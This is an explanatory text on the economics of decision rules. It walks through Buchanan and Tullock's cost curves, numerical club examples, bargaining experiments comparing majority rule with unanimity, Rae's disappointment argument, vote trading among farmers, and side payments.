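*Group size and decision rules in legislative bargaining* (Miller and Vanberg, 2014) reports a second experiment, which compared groups of three with groups of seven. The small groups bargained over £20 and the large ones over £50, and the amount halved each time a proposal failed. The table gives the share of first-round proposals that passed.

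| Rule | Three players | Seven players |
|---|---|---|
| Majority | 88% | 75% |
| Unanimity | 74% | 67% |

As Buchanan and Tullock predicted, larger groups failed more often under both rules, and unanimity caused more failures in groups of both sizes. Based on the book, Miller and Vanberg also expected the difference between the rules to be greater in large groups. Instead, the difference was 14 percentage points in groups of three and 8 in groups of seven, but this change was too uncertain to show that the difference shrinks as groups grow.

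The evidence for tougher behaviour under unanimity was weaker this time. Players in groups of three again rejected low offers more often under unanimity, but players in groups of seven did not. In the larger groups, people offered less than an equal seventh of the pie accepted 75 per cent of the time under unanimity and 51 per cent under majority rule. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because people under majority rule often hoped for a quarter of the pie, the equal share in a coalition of four. Of those offered less than a quarter, 78 per cent accepted under majority rule, close to the figure for unanimity. Overall, Miller and Vanberg found no general effect of the rule on a person's willingness to accept a given offer.

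The failures in large groups must therefore have other causes. A proposer who needs everyone's consent must win six other votes. Each of those players accepted 91 per cent of offers, and six people who decide independently at that rate will all accept only 57 per cent of the time. The actual figure was 67 per cent, presumably because several people often rejected the same bad proposal. Under unanimity, proposers in large groups also demanded more, an average of 1.28 times an equal share compared with 1.07 times in groups of three, and many people turned down anything less than an equal share.

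Holding out may therefore matter less for D(*k*) than Buchanan and Tullock thought, at least in groups of this size. But the students could bargain only by rejecting proposals, whereas Buchanan and Tullock had in mind people who bluff, threaten and talk for hours.

### What others learn from a refusal

A person may also reject an offer so that others will believe she doesn't need the deal. Piazolo and Vanberg (2025), in *Legislative bargaining with private information*, worked out when this makes sense. In their model, a proposer can use a sum of money to win the votes of two other players. Each of these players has a fallback, the amount he keeps if the talks collapse, and only he knows whether it is high or low. If the first proposal fails, either the talks collapse or the proposer gets one more try.

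Suppose the sum to be divided is 100, and a player's fallback, which he gets if there is no deal, is either 10 or 45. His fallback is actually 10, the proposer offers him 30, and there is an 80 per cent chance of a second round if he refuses. Under unanimity, he may hope that refusing will convince the proposer that his fallback is 45, so that she offers him 45 in the next round. If he expects this to work, refusing is worth 0.8 × 45 + 0.2 × 10 = 38 to him, so he turns down 30, even though it is three times his fallback.

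Under majority rule the proposer needs only one of the two votes. If she thinks he will demand a lot, she can win the other player's vote instead and leave him with nothing. Refusing is then worth 0.2 × 10 = 2 to him, so he accepts the 30. With the same fallback, he will accept a much smaller offer when someone else can replace him.

Agreement would benefit all three players in every version of this model, but perfectly rational players sometimes fail to reach it. They may fail if they can hide what they want and the opportunity may disappear. Buchanan and Tullock had thought it "reasonably certain" that rational bargainers would eventually reach an efficient deal.

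Piazolo and Vanberg also describe an exception in which majority rule causes more failures. Suppose the fallbacks are 0 or 30 and the proposer has only one try. Under majority rule, she can offer 30 to one player and keep 70 for certain. She can also offer both players nothing, which passes if at least one has a fallback of 0. This happens three times out of four and gives her 75 on average, so she takes the gamble. Under unanimity, the gamble is too risky, so she offers 30 to each player and keeps 40. The deal always passes under unanimity but fails a quarter of the time under majority rule.

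In a laboratory experiment, Piazolo and Vanberg (2025) found that under unanimity, people did use "no" votes as signals and groups agreed less often than under majority rule. The results for majority rule only partly matched the prediction that people would vote yes for fear of being left out.

### When a veto helps the group

A comparison of decision rules can go wrong if it assumes that the proposal would be the same under each rule. Bond and Eraslan (2010), in *Strategic Voting over Strategic Proposals*, point out that earlier work favoured majority rule because it made this assumption. In practice, proposers take the rule into account. For example, under the US Trust Indenture Act of 1939, a company can restructure certain debts only if all the creditors agree. A company that needs every creditor's agreement has reason to make a better offer than one that needs only half of them. In Bond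 and Eraslan's model, this can make unanimity better for the voters and sometimes for everyone. However, proposers do not always adapt. In *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*, Ali (2026) had language models bargain under unanimity, and they often proposed plans that one voter was sure to veto.

Delay is sometimes worthwhile. In *Bargaining in the Shadow of Uncertainty*, Agranov, Eraslan and Tergiman (2024) had groups of three divide a budget that might grow. After any round without agreement, there was a 20 per cent chance that the game would end with nothing for anyone. The budget was $24 in the first round. If the game continued to a second round, the budget was equally likely to be $24 or $48.

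A group that always waits for the $48 can expect some amount *W*. With a probability of 80 per cent there is another round, which brings either $48 or the same position as before, so

*W* = 0.8 × (½ × 48 + ½ × *W*),

which gives *W* = 32. Waiting is therefore better for the group than dividing $24 at once, and each member's equal share of *W* is about $10.67. But under majority rule, two members can take $12 each straight away and leave the third with nothing. Both do better than by waiting, and neither has to worry about being the one left out later. Under unanimity all three would need at least $10.67, which comes to more than $24, so they wait.

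The students behaved roughly this way. Groups put off dividing the small budget 80 per cent of the time under unanimity and 54 per cent under majority rule. This difference came from the votes, since about half of the proposers proposed nothing under each rule. When somebody proposed dividing the $24, the proposal failed 58 per cent of the time under unanimity and 7 per cent under majority rule. In almost half of the failures under unanimity, a single member stopped the group from settling too early.

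In another version, the larger budget was $96. Waiting was then so valuable that even two members splitting the $24 between themselves would have done better to wait, so in theory every group should have waited under both rules. Groups waited 95 per cent of the time under unanimity but only 73 per cent under majority rule. Agranov and colleagues attribute the difference to caution, because a member who waits under majority rule risks both the game ending and being left out of the larger budget.

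These results suggest that D(*k*) may not always rise with *k*. If an opportunity shrinks while people talk, as the £20 pie did, each extra vote the rule requires tends to raise D(*k*). If the opportunity may grow, a rule that requires many votes can stop a few members from taking their gains early at the others' expense, and D(*k*) may fall as *k* approaches *N*. The boat owners might be better off requiring only three votes to mend a leak but all five to sell the boat while prices are rising.

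## Finding the rule with the lowest total cost

Once a member has estimated both curves, she can compare the rules. In *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, Buchanan and Tullock have her add the two costs she expects under each rule and choose the rule with the smallest sum. In symbols, the best rule is the *k* that minimises

C(*k*) + D(*k*).

She can find it by raising *k* one vote at a time. Each extra vote saves her some external cost and adds some decision cost. She should keep adding votes while the saving is larger, and stop when the next vote would cost more than it saves. If *k* could take any value and not only whole numbers, she would stop where the saving and the added cost are equal:

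−C′(*k*) = D′(*k*).

Here C′ and D′ are the slopes of the two curves, and the minus sign is needed because C falls as *k* rises. Economists find a firm's most profitable output the same way. *The Rule of Unanimity* makes the similarity explicit by treating the fall in external cost as a benefit, so the best rule is the one where marginal benefit equals marginal decision cost.

### A club of nine

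Buchanan and Tullock drew their curves without numbers. To see how the method works, take an invented club of nine members, each of whom expects the costs

C(*k*) = *a*(9 − *k*)² and D(*k*) = *bk*².

*a* measures how much harm the club's decisions can do to a member, and *b* measures how troublesome the talks are. C takes this form if the number of harmful decisions and a member's chance of being left out both shrink in proportion to 9 − *k*. As Buchanan and Tullock expected, D rises faster and faster as *k* increases.

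The slope of C is −2*a*(9 − *k*) and the slope of D is 2*bk*. The marginal condition is therefore 2*a*(9 − *k*) = 2*bk*, which gives

*k*\* = 9*a*/(*a* + *b*).

If *a* is 1 and *b* is 0.25, *k*\* is 7.2. No club can require 7.2 votes, so the members have to compare whole numbers.

| Votes required | External cost | Decision cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 0.25 | 64.25 |
| 2 | 49 | 1 | 50 |
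| 3 | 36 | 2.25 | 38.25 |
| 4 | 25 | 4 | 29 |
| 5 | 16 | 6.25 | 22.25 |
| 6 | 9 | 9 | 18 |
| 7 | 4 | 12.25 | **16.25** |
| 8 | 1 | 16 | 17 |
| 9 | 0 | 20.25 | 20.25 |

The best rule requires seven votes, with a total cost of 16.25. Requiring a seventh vote lowers external cost by 5 and raises decision cost by 3.25, whereas requiring an eighth would lower external cost by 3 and raise decision cost by 3.75. A small mistake adds little to the total, since a rule of eight costs only 0.75 more. The members can therefore choose well with rough estimates, as long as they avoid rules that require only a few votes.

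Now suppose the talks become half as difficult, perhaps because AI agents conduct them. With *b* at 0.125, *k*\* is exactly 8, and the total cost falls to 9. Rousseau described the same effect in reverse in *The Social Contract*, where he wrote that the more urgent a matter is, the smaller the majority that should be enough to settle it.

If instead the talks stay the same but the club's decisions do only a quarter of the harm, *a* is 0.25 and *k*\* is 4.5. Rules of four and five then both have a total cost of 10.25. The club should choose five, because under a rule of four, four members could vote to sell the clubhouse while four others voted to extend it.

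Cutting *a* and *b* in the same proportion lowers the total cost but doesn't change the best rule. If both are halved from their original values, *k*\* is still 7.2 and the best rule is still seven, with a total cost of 8.125. Only the ratio between *a* and *b* matters to the choice, so a member needs some idea of how many evenings of talk she would give up to avoid an unwelcome decision. Rae (1969), in *Decision-Rules and Individual Values in Constitutional Choice*, doubted that the two costs can be added on any single scale.

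### When the ninth vote is worth having

Moving from eight votes to nine removes the remaining external cost, *a*, and adds 17*b* to the decision cost. Unanimity is therefore the club's best rule if 17*b* is less than *a*. For example, with *a* at 1 and *b* at 0.05, the total cost is 4.05 under unanimity and 4.20 under a rule of eight. If the decision cost is zero, unanimity is always best, as Buchanan and Tullock also conclude.

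But this leaves out holding out, which becomes a much greater temptation when nobody can be replaced. Suppose it adds a fixed cost *H* under unanimity and nothing under the other rules. Unanimity is then best only if

17*b* + *H* < *a*.

In the last example, an *H* of 0.20 is enough to give a rule of eight a lower total cost than unanimity. If *H* is greater than *a*, unanimity is never the best rule, even if talks cost nothing. A club that wants everyone's consent must therefore discourage holding out, because faster meetings alone may not be enough. Unanimity can still have the lowest total cost if decisions can ruin people. With *a* at 10, *b* at 0.25 and *H* at 5, requiring the ninth vote adds 9.25 in costs and removes 10.

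### Curves that bend the other way

The club's total cost has a single lowest point because both curves are convex. Each additional vote required reduces external cost by less than the one before and raises decision cost by more. Nguyen (2024), in *The Ambiguity of Determining the Optimal Majority*, objects that Buchanan and Tullock generally assumed this shape, though their own account of property rights contradicts it. They expected that when a decision can take someone's house, external cost stays high under most rules and drops sharply near unanimity. Decision costs can also level off, because the last few members may be easier to persuade than the first if they can see that most of their allies have already agreed.

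Suppose the nine members face the costs C(*k*) = 81 − *k*² and D(*k*) = 0.25(18*k* − *k*²), which both bend this way. The total cost is 72.25 under a rule of five, 37 under a rule of eight and 20.25 under unanimity, so stopping at seven or eight would be a mistake. If D were eight times as large, unanimity would cost 162, which might well be worse than having no collective decision. With curves like these, the members should compare unanimity with leaving the matter to individuals and ignore the rules in between.

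Nguyen offers the nearly unanimous votes of ruling Communist parties, where voting against the party line could end a career, as a real case in which unanimity is best. This is a poor illustration because those members could not safely use a veto. We can learn little about the merits of a unanimity rule from a unanimous result obtained by threats.

Nguyen also describes a case in which each extra vote required raises the decision cost by exactly as much as it lowers the external cost. Every rule then has the same total cost, so the members need some other reason to choose one, as the club did when choosing between four votes and five.

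Dougherty and colleagues found that the best rule also depends on how fast people can improve a proposal. In one set of simulations, 100 voters kept revising a rejected proposal until enough of them accepted it, and each round of talks cost every voter a little. When revisions improved the proposal quickly, the typical voter's best rule was 95 votes. When each revision improved it less than the one before, it was 82 votes. Voters in the group most likely to lose preferred slightly higher thresholds, 99 and 88 votes. When each round cost ten times as much, the best rules were much lower.

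### Why half the votes plus one is not special

Nothing in this method favours simple majority. In the club of nine, five votes are best for some values of *a* and *b*, and seven or eight for others. Buchanan and Tullock saw little reason to prefer 51 per cent of voters to 49 per cent. They argued that anyone who thinks the halfway point is special needs to show that one of the two cost curves has a sharp kink there.

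The economist Dennis Mueller later proposed such a kink, as Dougherty and colleagues recount. Suppose a proposal needs only 40 votes out of 100 to pass. A tax for street repairs could pass with 43 votes, and a proposal to cancel it could then pass with 45. Because a group could keep passing and cancelling the same proposal whenever half the votes or fewer are enough, Mueller added a fixed amount to the decision cost of all such rules.

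With *a* at 0.2 and *b* at 0.25, a rule of four costs the club 9 and a rule of five costs it 9.45. If contradictory decisions add more than 0.45 to the cost of the rule of four, the club should choose five. This could make majority rule common, since groups that would otherwise want two, three or four votes may all end up with a simple majority.

But some groups can avoid contradictions under a rule that requires less than a majority. The United States Supreme Court agrees to hear a case if four of its nine justices want to. The other five cannot cancel that decision, and hearing one case does not prevent the court from hearing another. Rae uses this example, as do Dougherty and colleagues. The kink therefore applies to decisions that a later vote can reverse or that exclude one another, such as the level of a tax.

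### Why a group should have several rules

Because *a* and *b* differ from one kind of decision to another, the best rule does too. Buchanan and Tullock even say that a group with a single rule for every decision has no constitution in the normal sense.

Suppose the club makes decisions about members' property, where *a* is 1, and about routine services, where *a* is 0.25. For both, *b* is 0.25. With a rule of seven for property and five for services, a member's expected cost is 16.25 + 10.25 = 26.50. The best single rule for both is six, which gives her an expected cost of 18 + 11.25 = 29.25, or 2.75 more than with two rules.

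But members may then argue about which rule applies. A new fence needs five votes if it is a routine service, but seven if it affects a neighbour's property. If these arguments add more than 2.75 to a member's total cost, she would be better off with a single rule requiring six votes. Buchanan and Tullock allow for this when they write that the number of rules should depend partly on the savings from using the same rule for many activities.

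Even under the rule of seven, each member of the club has an external cost of 4, so some of the club's decisions will fail the Pareto test. *The Rule of Unanimity* resolves this apparent paradox by applying the test to the choice of rules rather than to each decision. All nine members can agree to the rule of seven because each expects a lower total cost under it than under unanimity.

### Rae's argument for majority rule

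Rae came to a different conclusion by counting disappointments. A member is disappointed if a proposal she supports fails or one she opposes passes. She knows nothing about future proposals, so she assumes that everyone, including herself, is equally likely to be for or against each one, and that people decide independently. She minds every disappointment equally. Given these assumptions, she is disappointed least often under simple majority rule. Taylor (1969) proved this in *Proof of a theorem on majority rule*.

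Majority rule disappoints the fewest people because the larger side always wins. In a group of nine, where five votes are a majority, no vote can disappoint more than four people. If passing a proposal takes seven votes, three opponents can defeat six supporters, and if it takes only three, three supporters can defeat six opponents. Rae calculates that members of a committee of five get their way 22 times out of 32 under majority rule, but only 17 times out of 32 under unanimity.

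Nakada, Nitzan and Ui (2025), in *Robust Voting under Uncertainty*, drop the unrealistic assumption that people form opinions as if by tossing coins. They require only that, whatever the pattern of preferences, at least one member gets her way more than half the time. If a rule fails this test, then for some pattern of preferences every member would do at least as well under the opposite rule, which reverses every decision.

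A rule that requires seven of nine votes can fail this test. Suppose every proposal has six supporters, and members take turns being the three opponents. Every proposal fails, so each member gets her way only a third of the time, whereas she would get it two thirds of the time under a rule that always made the opposite decision. Nakada and colleagues prove that the only rules that always pass the test are weighted majority rules without ties, where some votes may count for more than others and the side with more weight wins. If all votes must count equally, the only such rule is simple majority.

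Buchanan and Tullock partly anticipated Rae's result. He notes that later in their book they suggested, without proof, that simple majority would tend to have the lowest cost under conditions much like his. In the club of nine, however, the best rule required seven votes. One reason the answers differ is that Rae assumes a member minds missing a good proposal as much as suffering a bad one.

In a footnote, Rae remarks that a conservative would probably give more weight to an unwanted change than to a missed improvement. Suppose all members of a group of nine give it three times the weight. If seven support a proposal, passing it disappoints two people, which counts as 6, and rejecting it disappoints seven, which counts as 7, so it should pass. If six support it, passing it counts as 9 and rejecting it as 6, so it should fail. The best rule for this group is therefore to require seven votes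 out of nine, even if talks take no time or effort.

### How much more a majority can achieve

Counting disappointments measures how often members get their way, but they may care more about how much they gain. Charroin and Vanberg (2024), in *Logrolling affects the relative performance of alternative q-majority rules*, compare the rules by expected payoff. Each of *N* members is equally likely to gain or lose from a project, and gains and losses average 1. Members vote sincerely, yes if they would gain and no if they would lose. If the project fails, everyone gets zero.

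Under a rule that requires *k* votes, a member's vote makes a difference only when exactly *k* − 1 of the others vote yes. The project then passes if she would gain and fails if she would lose, which is worth ½ to her on average. If fewer of the others vote yes, the project fails and she gets nothing. If more of them do, it passes, and she expects zero on average because she is as likely to lose as to gain.

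Her expected payoff is therefore proportional to the number of ways in which exactly *k* − 1 of the others can vote yes. This equals the number of groups of *k* members that include her. There are (*N* choose *k*) groups of *k* altogether, and she belongs to a share *k*/*N* of them. Under unanimity there is only one such group, the whole membership. The expected payoff under a rule of *k*, divided by the expected payoff under unanimity, is therefore

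(*k*/*N*) × (*N* choose *k*).

With nine members and a rule of five, there are 126 possible groups of five, and each member belongs to five ninths of them, or 70. Unanimity allows only one group, so majority rule is worth 70 times as much to a member as unanimity. The ratio is 56 for a rule of six, 28 for seven and 8 for eight.

Unanimity does so badly because all nine members favour only one project in 512. It protects them from every loss but blocks almost every project. The ratio assumes that members vote sincerely on each project. Charroin and Vanberg found in simulations that vote trading over many projects can put unanimity ahead.

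### Paying the losers

Guttman (1998), in *Unanimity and majority rule*, used the same kind of reasoning against Buchanan and Tullock. Suppose a project is worth 10 to each of eight members and costs the ninth 20. The group's net gain is 60, but under unanimity the ninth member will block the project. Before the members know which of them will bear the loss, each can expect to gain 60/9, or about 6.67. Unless they are averse to risk, they should all want a rule that lets the project through.

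Miller and Vanberg accept that people in this position would want the project to go ahead, but reply that unanimity need not prevent it. If each of the eight winners pays 3 to the ninth member, he receives 24 and ends up 4 better off, while the winners still gain 7 each, so everyone can vote yes. As with Wicksell's bridge, such payments are possible in principle whenever a project's gains exceed its losses. Guttman's objection and the ratio of 70 both concern proposals that members must accept or reject as they stand.

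The reply assumes that arranging compensation takes no time or effort. For that to be true, as Miller and Vanberg point out, someone would have to think of the right proposal and put it to a vote without anyone spending time on it. The members must also agree on a price. The ninth will accept anything above 20 and the others can pay up to 80, which leaves 60 to haggle over. If the talks drag on or fail, the loss Guttman worried about can return as a decision cost.

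If arranging compensation really were free, the case against majority rule would also disappear. Suppose five members would each gain 2 from a project and four would each lose 10. A majority would pass it, at a net loss of 30. But the four could pay 3 each, which would give the five 2.40 apiece to drop the project, and all nine would be better off than if it had passed. *The Disunity of Unanimity* argues more generally that if side payments are possible and bargaining is free, the voting rule makes no difference to what the group ends up doing. The rule still affects who pays, because under majority rule the four have to buy protection that a veto would have given them for nothing.

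Another difficulty is that only the ninth member knows how much he would lose from the project. He may claim to lose 50 when he would really lose 20. In *Why Voting?*, Drexl and Kleiner study whether a group can do better by letting members report how strongly they feel and using payments to keep them honest.

Suppose three members value a proposal at +10, −4 and −3. The total is +3, so it should pass. To stop people from exaggerating, a standard scheme has members report their values, and anyone whose report changes the result pays an amount equal to the loss this causes the others. The first member therefore pays 4 + 3 = 7. That money cannot go to the other two, because each could then collect more by overstating her loss. If it leaves the group, the three together end up with 3 − 7 = −4, which is worse than rejecting the proposal. An ordinary majority vote would have rejected it without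 any payments.

Drexl and Kleiner prove that this waste is unavoidable under three conditions: honesty must be each member's best policy whatever the others report, the decision must not depend on who holds which opinion, and the group must receive no outside money. For a broad class of preferences, the group then does best to use no payments and to vote by simple or qualified majority. The result depends on the first condition. If honesty only has to be each member's best policy on average, given what members expect of one another, some payment schemes reach the efficient decision without losing any money.

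Drexl and Kleiner's conclusion also depends on allowing a decision to leave some members worse off. If nobody may end up worse off than if the proposal had failed, they find that unanimity is the best rule.

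## Allowing for vote trading and unequal stakes

A vote records which side a member is on but not how much she cares. Rae avoids this difficulty in his argument for majority rule by assuming that everyone minds every disappointment equally. Suppose instead that three of the five boat owners would each gain 1 from a ban on dogs, while the other two, who own dogs, would each lose 10. If the owners vote on the ban by itself, it passes and leaves the group 17 worse off.

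The dog owners might stop the ban with a trade. Carl mildly favours the ban and also wants a better anchor. He would gain 5 from the anchor after paying his share, but each of the other four would lose 1, so nobody else supports it. If the dog owners vote for the anchor and Carl votes against the ban, he gains 5 instead of 1, and each of them loses 1 instead of 10. In this kind of vote trading, called logrolling, members support each other's proposals against their own preferences on single issues.

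The trade turns the group's loss of 17 into a gain of 1. But the two owners who took no part lose the ban and have to help pay for the anchor, which leaves each of them 2 worse off. They could promise Carl the anchor themselves if he keeps backing the ban, but the dog owners have much more at stake and can keep adding promises until the others give up.

### Where people can trade votes

In their tenth chapter, *Simple Majority Voting*, Buchanan and Tullock suggest that a referendum to deny Southern Democrats free radio time might have won a national majority, even if few of its supporters cared much. Congress would never have passed it, because the Southerners would have offered their votes on other bills to anyone willing to oppose it. In a referendum, they would have had nothing to offer. Voters also find it hard to trade with each other in referendums, because each has little influence,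 does not know when the next referendum will come, and cannot check how anyone else voted in a secret ballot. Trading is easiest where a few people vote openly on a long series of proposals, as in a parliament.

Voters in a large electorate can trade votes indirectly. A party may put farm subsidies and a new harbour into one programme, hoping to attract farmers who don't care about the harbour and dockers who don't care about the farms. Buchanan and Tullock call this implicit logrolling. A voter may even choose a party for one policy while disliking the rest of its programme.

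Vote trading changes a result only if the minority cares more than the majority. If both sides care equally, the majority can match any offer. Buchanan and Tullock think some trading is therefore easy to defend morally, but they include it in their model because politicians do it.

### A hundred farmers and their roads

Their main example is a township of 100 farmers. Four or five farmers depend on each local road to reach the highway. Any farmer can propose a repair to a road, and if a majority approves, all 100 share the cost through a property tax.

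Suppose, with invented figures, that there are 20 roads with five farmers on each. A basic repair costs 100 per road, or 1 for every farmer in the township, and is worth 30 to each of the five farmers on the road, or 150 in total. A smoother surface costs another 100 per road and is worth a further 15 to each of the five, or 75 in total. The basic repair is therefore worth its cost, but the smoother surface is not.

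If the farmers vote on one road at a time and never trade, the township repairs nothing, because 95 of them vote against paying for a road they do not use. They would do better if each farmer voted for the standard he would want applied to every road, given that he must help pay for them all. He would pay 20 for basic repairs everywhere and gain 30 from the repairs to his own road, so he would vote for them. He would vote against the smooth surface, which would cost him another 20 for a gain of 15. Buchanan and Tullock call farmers who vote this way "Kantians", after Immanuel Kant's principle that people should act only on rules they could want everyone to follow. If the farmers want different standards, the majority will vote to maintain every road to the median standard.

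A farmer can gain by abandoning this practice. If he votes for every repair to his own road and against repairs to all the others, his road improves and his taxes fall. Suppose the 55 farmers on eleven of the roads agree to vote for repairs to one another's roads and against repairs to the rest. They can also give themselves the smooth surface, because it costs each of them only 11. The other 45 farmers pay the same taxes and get no repairs.

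This majority is unlikely to last. The 45 farmers outside it can stop behaving like Kantians and offer the farmers on two of the eleven roads excellent maintenance if they change sides. That creates a new majority of 55, which is just as easy to break up. Buchanan and Tullock therefore expect the farmers on each road to make their own bargains with those on ten other roads instead of forming a fixed coalition. Because these bargains overlap, every road gets both repairs.

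| How the farmers vote | Repairs to each road | Cost per farmer | Gain per farmer | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One road at a time, without trading | None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| By one standard for all roads | Basic | 20 | 30 | 10 |
| By trading with ten other roads | Basic and smooth surface | 40 | 45 | 5 |

Trading is better here than voting on each road separately, but it leads the township to spend too much. When a farmer agrees to a bargain for smooth surfaces, he counts his share of the cost of eleven roads, which is 11. But he also has to pay for the other nine, which are smoothed under bargains he voted against. If he refuses to bargain, he still pays for everyone else's roads and his own gets no repairs.

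A larger required majority makes each farmer take more of the cost into account. If a repair needed 80 votes, he would have to bargain with 15 other roads. A smooth surface would then cost him 16 within his own bargain, and he would reject it. This is one reason the external-cost curve falls as *k* rises, but the farmers would also spend more time making deals.

Buchanan and Tullock argue that the farmers would keep trading votes even if they saw where this leads. They compare the farmers to trade unions, which demand higher wages even though other unions will follow and prices will rise, because the first union to act gains for a while. It is in a farmer's interest to hold back only if he trusts all the others to do the same. But even a farmer who goes on trading has reason to support a new rule that would bind everyone.

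### Paying for votes with money

A farmer can get support for their own road only by voting for other people's roads, so some of the township's money goes to roads that do not need it. *Majority Rule, Game Theory, and Pareto Optimality*, the book's twelfth chapter, examines what happens if members can instead pay each other money for support, which economists call side payments.

Such payments can prevent waste, as when four club members pay the other five to drop a project that does more harm than good. But they don't stop a majority from taking a minority's money. If the majority can tax the others and keep the money, the transfer wastes nothing, so the minority can't offer a deal that would leave both sides better off.

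Side payments can also direct money to where it does the most good. Say Ada, Ben and Cora receive an outside grant of $1, which would be worth $10 if spent on Ada's road, $5 on Ben's and $1 on Cora's. Without side payments, Ben and Cora might outvote Ada and split the grant between their own roads, for a total benefit of $3. With side payments, they can let Ada have the whole grant and charge her for their votes. Even if Ben alone could decide, he would do better to sell the decision to Ada for between $5 and $10. With side payments, then, the grant goes to Ada's road under any decision rule. Buchanan and Tullock find it paradoxical that openly buying and selling votes can improve matters. But unanimity is still the only rule under which every change is sure to leave nobody worse off.

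Most democracies forbid people to sell their votes. Vote trading is barter that partly replaces such sales, and it becomes more like money as the range of issues widens, because members then have more to exchange. Researchers have also designed markets for votes, which Casella and Macé review in *Does Vote Trading Improve Welfare?* Under quadratic voting, for example, one vote costs 1, two cost 4 and three cost 9. Since each additional vote costs more than the one before, someone who cares three times as much as her neighbour will buy about three times as many votes. But when people pay for votes with money, they can express only as much concern as they can afford.

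### A trade that hurts the group

A trade can also leave a group worse off than if its members had voted for what they wanted. Charroin and Vanberg show this with three voters and three projects. The table gives each voter's gain or loss if a project passes.

| | Project A | Project B | Project C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | −4 | 5 | −4 |
| Voter 2 | −4 | −2 | 4 |
| Voter 3 | 2 | −1 | 3 |
| Total | −6 | 2 | 3 |

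If everyone votes sincerely under majority rule, only C passes. The voters get −4, 4 and 3, for a total of 3. But voter 1 badly wants B and voter 3 wants A, so they can agree to vote for both. All three projects then pass, and the voters get −3, −2 and 4, for a total of −1. Voters 1 and 3 each gain 1 from their deal, while voter 2 loses 6.

Under unanimity, nothing passes if everyone votes sincerely. The three voters can still agree to pass B and C together, which gives them payoffs of 1, 2 and 2, for a total of 5. They cannot add A, because voter 1 would refuse a package with an overall loss of 3 for them.

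The deal between voters 1 and 3 is as fragile as the farmers' majority. Voter 2 can offer voter 1 a better deal, in which they pass B and reject A, while C still passes. Voter 1 then gains 1 instead of losing 3, and voter 2 gains 2 instead of losing 2. But voters 2 and 3 would both prefer C alone, so they can then agree to reject B. The group is then back where it started, and voters 1 and 3 can make their original deal again, so the result depends on when the bargaining stops.

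To find out whether such losses are typical, Charroin and Vanberg simulated groups of three and five voters who faced between 3 and 18 projects. For each combination, they generated 10,000 random sets of gains and losses. The simulated voters took turns making whatever deal helped them most, regardless of harm to others, and voted on the projects in a deal as soon as they made it. The table shows some of the average payoffs, scaled so that the payoff from sincere voting under unanimity is 1.

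| Voters | Projects | Unanimity with trading | Majority rule with trading | Majority rule without trading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 1.24 | 1.84 | 2 |
| 3 | 18 | 1.87 | 1.52 | 2 |
| 5 | 9 | 3.73 | 3.75 | 6 |
| 5 | 18 | 4.84 | 2.98 | 6 |

Trading raised payoffs under unanimity and lowered them under majority rule, and both effects grew with the number of projects. Unanimity began to produce higher payoffs than majority rule at nine projects in groups of three and at twelve in groups of five. With more projects, voters who need everyone's consent can find more packages that suit them all, while a majority can find more deals that benefit its members but harm other people.

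These results count against Buchanan and Tullock's expectation that vote trading in any form will tend to lower external costs. The effect of trading seems to depend on what would happen without it. In the township, sincere voting would leave every road unrepaired, so even wasteful trading is an improvement. In the simulations, sincere majority voting already did fairly well, and trading mostly made the results worse. The simulated voters made their deals without spending any time or effort, which makes unanimity look better than it would in practice.

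### How people traded in the laboratory

Charroin and Vanberg then ran an experiment with 144 people at Heidelberg University. Half voted under majority rule and half under unanimity. In each of 18 rounds, participants formed new groups of three and voted on three projects. Everyone could see what each project was worth to the others. They had three minutes to vote and could talk in a chat box, but their promises weren't binding.

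Under majority rule, people traded much less than a model of selfish voters predicted, especially when a trade would hurt the group. Groups made about 45 per cent of the predicted trades that would raise their total payoff, but only 22 per cent of those that would lower it. The model also predicted that 67 per cent of projects with a negative total payoff would pass, but only 36 per cent did. For projects with a positive total payoff, it predicted 81 per cent, close to the actual 77 per cent.

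Concern for the third member may explain some of this restraint, but some people may also have passed up harmful deals because they stood to gain little from them. Deals that helped the group gave the two partners a joint gain of 15 to 21 points, compared with 6 to 15 for harmful ones. When Charroin and Vanberg took the partners' gain into account, a deal's effect on the whole group no longer made a clear difference.

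Distrust prevented other deals. Some participants promised a vote and changed it in the last seconds, after their partner had confirmed his. "There are some sharks here," one participant wrote in the chat. The groups changed every round, so nobody could build a reputation for keeping promises. Members of a lasting committee have more reason to be reliable. Charroin and Vanberg cite a model by Macé and Treibich in which such members support projects that benefit the group as a whole, because they expect others to do the same for them later.

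The experiment also gives some idea of the decision costs that the simulations left out. Under unanimity, participants took an average of 87 seconds to confirm their votes, compared with 61 seconds under majority rule, and wrote almost twice as many lines of chat. Even so, groups under unanimity passed no project in 24 per cent of rounds. They made 67 per cent of the predicted deals involving two projects, but only 23 per cent of those involving three. Real groups may therefore do less damage under majority rule than the simulations suggest, and also miss some of the gains available under unanimity.

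### Charges and general rules

User charges can limit harmful trades, just as they can stop households from ordering wasteful street repairs. If the five farmers on each road had to pay for its repair themselves, each would pay 20, which is more than the smooth surface is worth to him but less than the basic repair is worth. But they would have to agree on how to split the bill, and one might refuse to pay because he knows the other four would still gain at 25 each. A charge therefore replaces bargaining across the township with bargaining among neighbours. Buchanan and Tullock treat a postal service funded by postage as a different activity from one funded by taxes, because a member has less to fear from the service funded by postage.

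The township could instead require the same standard of repair for all roads. Nobody could then vote to repair only his own road, and a single vote on the standard would replace dozens of deals. This lowers both decision costs and external costs, but a quiet lane gets the same standard of repair as a busy road. The rule also works only for similar decisions. Buchanan and Tullock think no formula could weigh irrigation in the West against dredging Baltimore's harbour or aid to Israel.

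Such a rule has to cover taxes as well as benefits. When everyone pays the same tax, a majority will support a project for its own members only if they value it at more than about half its cost, because they pay about half the bill. If the majority can choose who pays, this limit disappears. Suppose a flood wall costs 4 and is worth 1 each to Ada, Ben and Cora. Ada and Ben will vote for it if Cora has to pay the whole bill, although the group loses 1. They would still vote for it if it cost 40 and Cora could afford it.

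### A second chamber

Electing representatives lowers decision costs but makes it easier for a minority to get its way. A bill needs a majority in parliament, and each member needs only a majority in her own district. If 25 voters are split into five districts of five, nine voters can pass a bill if three of them live in each of three districts. As the districts grow in number and size, the share of voters needed falls towards a quarter.

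*The Bicameral Legislature*, the book's sixteenth chapter, explains how a second chamber can help. Suppose a country has three workers, three property owners and three traders. In the House, each group has one seat, so the workers' and owners' representatives can pass a tax on the traders. In the Senate, each senator represents one worker, one owner and one trader. The tax needs two votes there as well, and it will fail if one of the two senators whose votes it needs had to have a trader's vote to win his seat.

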